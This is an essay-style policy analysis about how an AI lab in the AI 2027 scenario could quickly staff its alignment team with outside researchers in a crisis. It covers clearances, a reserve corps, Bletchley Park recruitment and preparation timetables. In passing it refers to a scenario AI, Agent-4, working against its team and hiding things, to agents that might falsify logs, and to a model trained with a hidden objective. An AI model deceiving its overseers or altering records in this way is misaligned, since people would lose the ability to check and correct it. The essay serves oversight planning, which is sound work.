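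Experiments give the claim some support. In 2006 the psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, too little to identify the best candidate alone. Groups that initially agreed on a worse candidate hardly ever found the best one, but groups that initially disagreed did better, even if no member had started with the right answer. Having one dissenter helped a group as much as having three different opinions.

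Newcomers can also improve a group without contributing new ideas. In an experiment that Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale reported in 2009, a fourth person joined groups of three that were working on a problem. Groups solved the problem more often when the newcomer came from a different social group than when the newcomer came from their own, although they felt less confident and thought the discussion had gone worse. The improvement came from the existing members, who behaved differently with an outsider present.

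Both experiments used small groups and short problems with a known answer, so they are only a rough guide to OpenBrain. But they suggest that a few outsiders could provide much of the benefit, and that the company wouldn't need forty just to break up a consensus. They also suggest that a team might dislike the arrangement that works best for it.

Adding experts helps more with independent review, in which people judge the same work separately. NeurIPS tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending some papers to two committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that the conference would have rejected about half of the accepted papers if it had run the process again. About half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective.

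Averaging several reviewers' scores removes some of that noise. If the quality of the work accounts for half the variation in one reviewer's scores, it accounts for 75% of the variation in the average of three independent reviewers' scores, and 83% with five. But with five readers per report, the same team can read only a fifth as many reports, so OpenBrain should reserve multiple reviews for its most important decisions.

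Reviewers need to form their views before they hear one another's. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked people to estimate facts such as crime figures, then let some of them see what others had answered. The people who saw other answers moved closer together and became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. The vigorous arguments in OpenBrain's enlarged team are useful, but each member should write down a verdict before the arguing starts.

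Independent review doesn't remove errors that the whole field shares. Outside alignment researchers have read many of the same papers as OpenBrain's staff, and some have attended the same training programmes. Bowkis and colleagues list shared human biases among the reasons several pieces of evidence can be wrong together. An outsider from security or statistics might question assumptions that every alignment researcher accepts, but would need longer to learn the problem.

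Adding experts can make a bad decision easier to justify. If each expert independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly approving an unsafe method, the chance that at least one approves is 40% among ten experts and 92% among fifty. Leaders who need only one respected expert to support what they already want are more likely to find one in the larger group, which is close to what happens at DeepCent. OpenBrain can prevent this by counting every verdict and deciding in advance how many objections would stop the project.

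### The last model that people can check

Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that an AI that speeds up research more than about 25 times would have much better research taste than the best humans. Agent-4, at 70 times, is well above that level, and Safer-1, at 20 times, is a little below it. Human researchers may therefore still have ideas as good as Safer-1's. Safer-2 is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so by January 2028 the main reason to rely on human judgement is that the humans, unlike the AIs, are not under suspicion.

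The models' reasoning also becomes harder to read. The table lists the size of each fleet and who can follow each model's reasoning, according to the scenario.

| Model | Copies and thinking speed | Human-speed thinking per week | Who can follow its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4, September 2027 | 300,000 at 50 times | 2.5 billion hours | Not people, and Agent-3 only in part |
| Safer-1, November 2027 | Not given | Unknown | People |
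| Safer-2, January 2028 | Not given | Unknown | People |
| Safer-3, February 2028 | 400,000 at 75 times | 5 billion hours | Safer-2 |
| Safer-4, April 2028 | Almost a million at 40 times | Up to 6.7 billion hours | Earlier models, if the plan works |

After Safer-2, OpenBrain relies on each model to check the next. People can ask Safer-2 about Safer-3 and look for mistakes in its answers, but they can't check Safer-3's reasoning themselves. A mistake about Safer-2 could therefore affect every later model. The first intake has about three months before the team settles on Safer-2. The second has about one month and would spend most of it learning the job.

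By April, the human researchers "can't hope to keep up". The tests of Safer-4 suggest that the team's methods would catch a model working against the team, but AI systems wrote most of the tests and most of the safety case. The models tutor the technical staff, but too slowly for them to catch up with the research. Even with 1,000 more researchers, each hour of human reading would have to cover more than 130,000 hours of AI thinking, and the new researchers would have to rely on the same models to explain it.

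## Preparing before a crisis, and how much time it saves

People have the most influence over OpenBrain's models in the roughly 13 weeks between October 2027 and January 2028, when the team settles on Safer-2. Each week that outside researchers spend on contracts, clearance forms or missing passwords uses up about 8% of that time. OpenBrain could have done much of this work months or years earlier.

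### People, employers and clearances

The cheapest preparation is a list of people to call. On the smaller estimate, about 125 people outside the companies have a year's experience with leading models and could work in the United States within weeks. One part-time employee could keep track of their specialisms, citizenship and employers, and ask whether they would join in a crisis. The lab could then skip the search and much of the persuasion when a crisis came.

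Lists like this tend to lapse. Manifund's *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team* describes a reserve for global catastrophes, started by people who give great weight to humanity's long-term future. Its organisers found reservists, and the next step was for the most committed to ask their bosses to release them in an emergency. Several people took over the project in turn, and each gave up. Someone probably needs to be paid to maintain such a list.

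Employers are a harder problem. The Institute for Law & AI expects them to resist lending experts in a crisis, when they need those experts most. It suggests copying the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which signs contracts with suppliers before disasters happen. Experts could also work on "zero-hour" terms, paid only for the hours they serve. If such agreements meant that three-quarters of people were willing and free to start, rather than half, the shortlist would grow from about 60 to about 95.

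The Institute's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. Its members would keep their ordinary jobs, and the government would clear them in advance and call them up in a crisis. They would serve as Special Government Employees, a legal status for people expected to work for the government on no more than 130 days a year. Members working five days a week would use up the 130 days in 26 weeks, almost exactly the period in which OpenBrain's outside researchers matter. Those working seven days a week would use them up in early February, although someone who unexpectedly serves longer keeps the status for the rest of the year.

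Reservists could keep their usual salaries, but criminal law would still bar them from government work that directly affects their own finances, which would be a problem for anyone with shares in an AI company.

Clearing researchers before a crisis removes the longest delay. The investigations cost several thousand dollars each, so clearing 300 people would cost perhaps $2 million. The government can clear people only for a job, which the reserve would supply. A clearance lapses after two years without use, and early clearance doesn't help researchers who are not citizens. Clearance may also put off people who value their freedom to publish, because anyone given access to the most sensitive material must submit related writing for review for life.

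### Preparations inside the lab

Embedded evaluators already have laptops, desks and some knowledge of where the logs are. METR's team of six at Anthropic could not replace forty newcomers, but a similar team at OpenBrain could show the newcomers around on their first day.

The lab can also prepare its records. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took 17 days to give METR and Redwood a nearly complete set of records. A lab that continuously copied its agents' transcripts to storage that no model could alter would have them ready at once, and the agents could not falsify them afterwards. But a spy would then find many of the lab's secrets in one place.

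Suppose two insiders spend a month, or 320 hours in total, writing a guide to the lab's systems, and it saves insiders an hour of teaching per newcomer each week. With forty newcomers, the guide takes eight weeks to save as much time as it took to write. It is still worth writing, because the lab can spare insiders' time much more easily in a quiet month than in October 2027. AI systems could keep the guide up to date if a person checked the changes.

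Computing power is the most expensive thing to reserve. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenBrain's computing costs at $40 billion for 2026, so 1% would be about $33 million a month. That would cover the $27 million that forty newcomers would need if they analysed records at the rate METR and Redwood did, but would leave little for training experiments. OpenBrain could use the reserved computers for other work if the alignment team had the right to interrupt it.

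OpenAI has shown how weak a promise of computing power can be. In July 2023 it set up a team to align superhuman AI and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. If a lab reserves computing power for alignment, someone outside its management needs to be able to enforce the reservation.

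Practice exercises save time by letting people get to know one another before they have to work together. *Case for emergency response teams* draws on the experience of a group that did research and forecasting during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group was effective only because its core members already knew each other, and it would have done better if they had trained together first. It was often short of project managers, especially ones who could also do research, so the list should include some.

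The Institute for Law & AI suggests joint exercises perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside big AI conferences. If eighty reservists attended two two-day exercises a year, they would together lose about 1.4 person-years of other work annually.

Anthropic has already shown what an exercise could look like. In 2025 its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded within days. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The newcomers in AI 2027 face a similar task when they question Agent-4, although Agent-4 is much better at hiding things.

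### What governments have begun

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force will reach out to AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that the force will not be a research laboratory. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due in early February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement.

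The force could still lead to a reserve, though the tasks reported in October don't include recruiting outside researchers. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says the charter includes reviewing how the government learns about breaches and hacks, and recommending a stronger federal response under existing authorities. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists Scott Kupor among the force's members. He runs the Office of Personnel Management, which the Institute for Law & AI says could create a special hiring route for a reserve without Congress. Higher pay for reservists would probably need a new law.

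Other proposals build on existing institutions. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's small AI testing body, and giving it an emergency-response directorate and special hiring powers. China is extending its general emergency framework to advanced AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the framework has four phases (prevent, warn, respond and recover) and that the practical mechanisms for the first two are still being developed.

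There is even less at the international level. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that no international body has the job of coordinating a response to AI incidents, and that nobody has technical experts in place to diagnose them. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends relying on networks of experts who already meet regularly. Such networks could also help a lab find people abroad, but they would not solve its citizenship problems.

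### The list that staffed Bletchley Park

Britain's Government Code and Cypher School, which broke foreign ciphers, had 55 staff in 1919 and grew slowly for most of the next twenty years. Its head, Alastair Denniston, expected to need many more people if war came. The London Review of Books' *Bombes, Cribs and Colossi* says that by 1938 he was already seeking out mathematicians, scholars and chess champions. A colleague quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Alastair Denniston* recalled that Denniston dined with academics at Oxford and Cambridge and came home with promises from them.

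In a 1944 memoir, Denniston recalled that the Treasury had approved in advance the pay for 56 senior recruits and 30 women who knew foreign languages. He also ran short courses to show recruits what the work would involve. One recruit was the mathematician Alan Turing, who was helping the school part-time before the war.

Britain declared war on 3 September 1939, and Turing reported to Bletchley Park, the school's wartime home, the next day. Others arrived within days or weeks. Government files cited in *The Y Service 1939-1945* record them as "War Reserve Staff". Denniston vetted people quickly by relying on tutors and former colleagues who knew them. Bletchley Park's *Alastair Denniston* calls this recruitment perhaps his greatest contribution to the codebreakers' success.

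Getting results took longer than recruiting. Bletchley Park first read wartime messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine, in January 1940, about four months after the recruits arrived. Polish codebreakers had given it a large head start by sharing their methods and a copy of the machine in July 1939. Later recruits also needed time to train. According to the British Academy, about twenty classical scholars took a six-month crash course in Japanese in 1942. Denniston's list removed most of the delay in recruiting but did much less to shorten the time recruits needed to become productive.

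It also covered only one kind of shortage. In October 1941 Turing and three colleagues wrote to Winston Churchill that they lacked clerks, typists and machine operators, and Churchill ordered his staff to give them what they needed. Smith (2021), in *Bletchley Park and Big Science*, argues that Bletchley Park resembled a university common room at first but soon became an industrial operation with machines and a vast staff. OpenBrain's AI systems can do the clerks' work, so its equivalent shortage would probably be computing power, which a list of brilliant people would not fix.

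### Calling out a reserve

Public health has standing reserves that governments use regularly. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Britain set up the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team in 2016, with £20 million for its first five years. The team has around a dozen core specialists, including epidemiologists and microbiologists, plus reservists, and aims to send people abroad within 48 hours of a request. In its first two years it helped with emergencies including plague in Madagascar, diphtheria among refugees in Bangladesh and Lassa fever in Nigeria. Between outbreaks, its members research how to respond to them.

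In 2013 Michigan created a volunteer reserve for cyberattacks, the Michigan Cyber Civilian Corps, which grew to about 100 experts. But it could act only if the governor declared a cyber emergency, and he never did. In 2017 the state passed a law that let officials call on the volunteers for smaller incidents.

OpenBrain also has to wait for a political decision, because it starts recruiting only after the committee's vote in October. If the safety team could call up a reserve based on its September memo, the newcomers could start several weeks earlier. Frequent use would keep the reserve in practice. The Hugging Face attack and the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 would have been good reasons to call it up.

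### A timetable

Recruitment comes first, because vetting can't start until a person agrees to come. Vetting and access can overlap, since the lab can collect its records and prepare accounts while the government checks people. Ramp-up comes last, although newcomers can read unclassified material while they wait. The total time is recruitment, plus the longer of vetting and access, plus ramp-up. The table gives the weeks needed for a first intake of about forty established alignment researchers.

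| Step | Unprepared lab, low | Unprepared lab, high | Prepared lab, low | Prepared lab, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 3 | 18 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Vetting (overlaps with access) | 1 | 35 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Access (overlaps with vetting) | 2.5 | 9 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Ramp-up | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 7.5 | 57 | 2 | 9.5 |

For the unprepared lab, the three-week recruitment estimate assumes that the lab contracts with whole teams, and the 18-week estimate is how long the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce took to reach about 20 researchers. The vetting estimates range from the time needed for a presidential order to the average time for a Top Secret clearance. The access estimates are based on how long OpenAI took to assemble its records for METR and Redwood and how long it took to sign up embedded evaluators. The two-week ramp-up estimate is how long an experienced newcomer takes to make up for the time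 spent teaching them, and the four-week estimate is how long METR and Redwood took to publish their findings.

The estimate that a prepared lab needs half a week to recruit is based on Bletchley Park and Britain's health team. The high figure is based on the Institute for Law & AI's estimate that an order under an existing government contract takes weeks, or one to two months at worst. Agencies have five working days to accept one another's clearances. The figure for preparation's effect on ramp-up is a guess, because nobody has measured it.

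The scenario allows about a month. An unprepared lab misses that deadline even if everything goes well, and a prepared lab meets it only if things go fairly well. But even if things go badly, a prepared lab takes only two weeks longer than an unprepared lab does when everything goes well.

At the slow end, vetting takes most of the time an unprepared lab needs, 35 of the 57 weeks. The middle of the range is more useful for deciding what to prepare. Suppose recruitment takes seven weeks, an interim clearance six, access four and ramp-up three. The next table shows how the total changes as the lab prepares different things.

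| Prepared in advance | Recruitment | Vetting | Access | Ramp-up | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Records and accounts | 7 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Written guides | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| List and employer agreements | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| List, agreements and clearances | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Preparing records and accounts saves no time on its own, because the newcomers are still waiting for clearance when the records are ready. It saves three weeks if they already have clearances. The list and the agreements save the most on their own, but the lab has to make nearly all the preparations to get the total down to a month. A fully prepared lab would still have nine of the 13 weeks before Safer-2, while an unprepared lab would have used them all.

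Most of the second intake would be machine-learning researchers new to alignment, who need at least ten weeks to get going. Even with instant recruitment, vetting and access, they would not be ready until at least six weeks after the month ended. The lab could prepare for this by teaching them beforehand. If 200 researchers took a ten-week course and each had three hours a week with a mentor, as in the MATS programme, the mentors would spend 6,000 hours on it, or about three years of one person's work. The students would together give up about forty years of work. That is a lot for the alignment field but fairly little for companies with thousands of researchers.

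### The case against preparing

It is hard to object to the cost of lists, contracts and exercises, but keeping top researchers on standby would be harder to justify. *Case for emergency response teams* warns that the opportunity cost of leaving them "benched" might be too high, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks that hundreds of permanent government specialists on competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive. Both prefer a reserve whose members keep their regular jobs.

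The names on a list stay accurate longer than the details about each person. A complete list of people in the field made in October 2026 would still include everyone who, in October 2027, met OpenBrain's requirement of a year's experience. Their employers, willingness and clearances may have changed, and their knowledge of leading models might be out of date. Two exercises a year would reveal most of these changes, because people who had lost interest would stop coming.

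If officials repeated the removals of May 2027, they could also misuse a list of alignment researchers to decide whom to push out. A university or non-profit would be a safer place to keep the list.

A more serious worry is that companies would count on the reserve to help them late in a crisis. An executive who wants to train a risky model could argue that forty experts are ready to help if it goes wrong. There is no direct evidence on how much this would change decisions, and AI companies already race hard without a reserve. A reserve might also make it easier to slow down, since the company would have people to use the pause well. Companies could be required to stop using the suspect model when they call for help. That would make the reserve a poor excuse for taking risks, but it would also give executives a reason to delay the call, so the safety team or embedded evaluators should be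 able to make it without them.

The best alternative to a reserve is to hire the same people earlier. If OpenBrain had hired forty more alignment researchers in 2026, they would have known its systems by October 2027, and some of them might have noticed sooner what Agent-4 was doing. At a million dollars a year each, they would have cost 0.1% of the company's computing bill. A lab that takes alignment seriously should hire early first. The reserve is mainly useful when a lab doesn't, or when researchers will join only after something has gone wrong.
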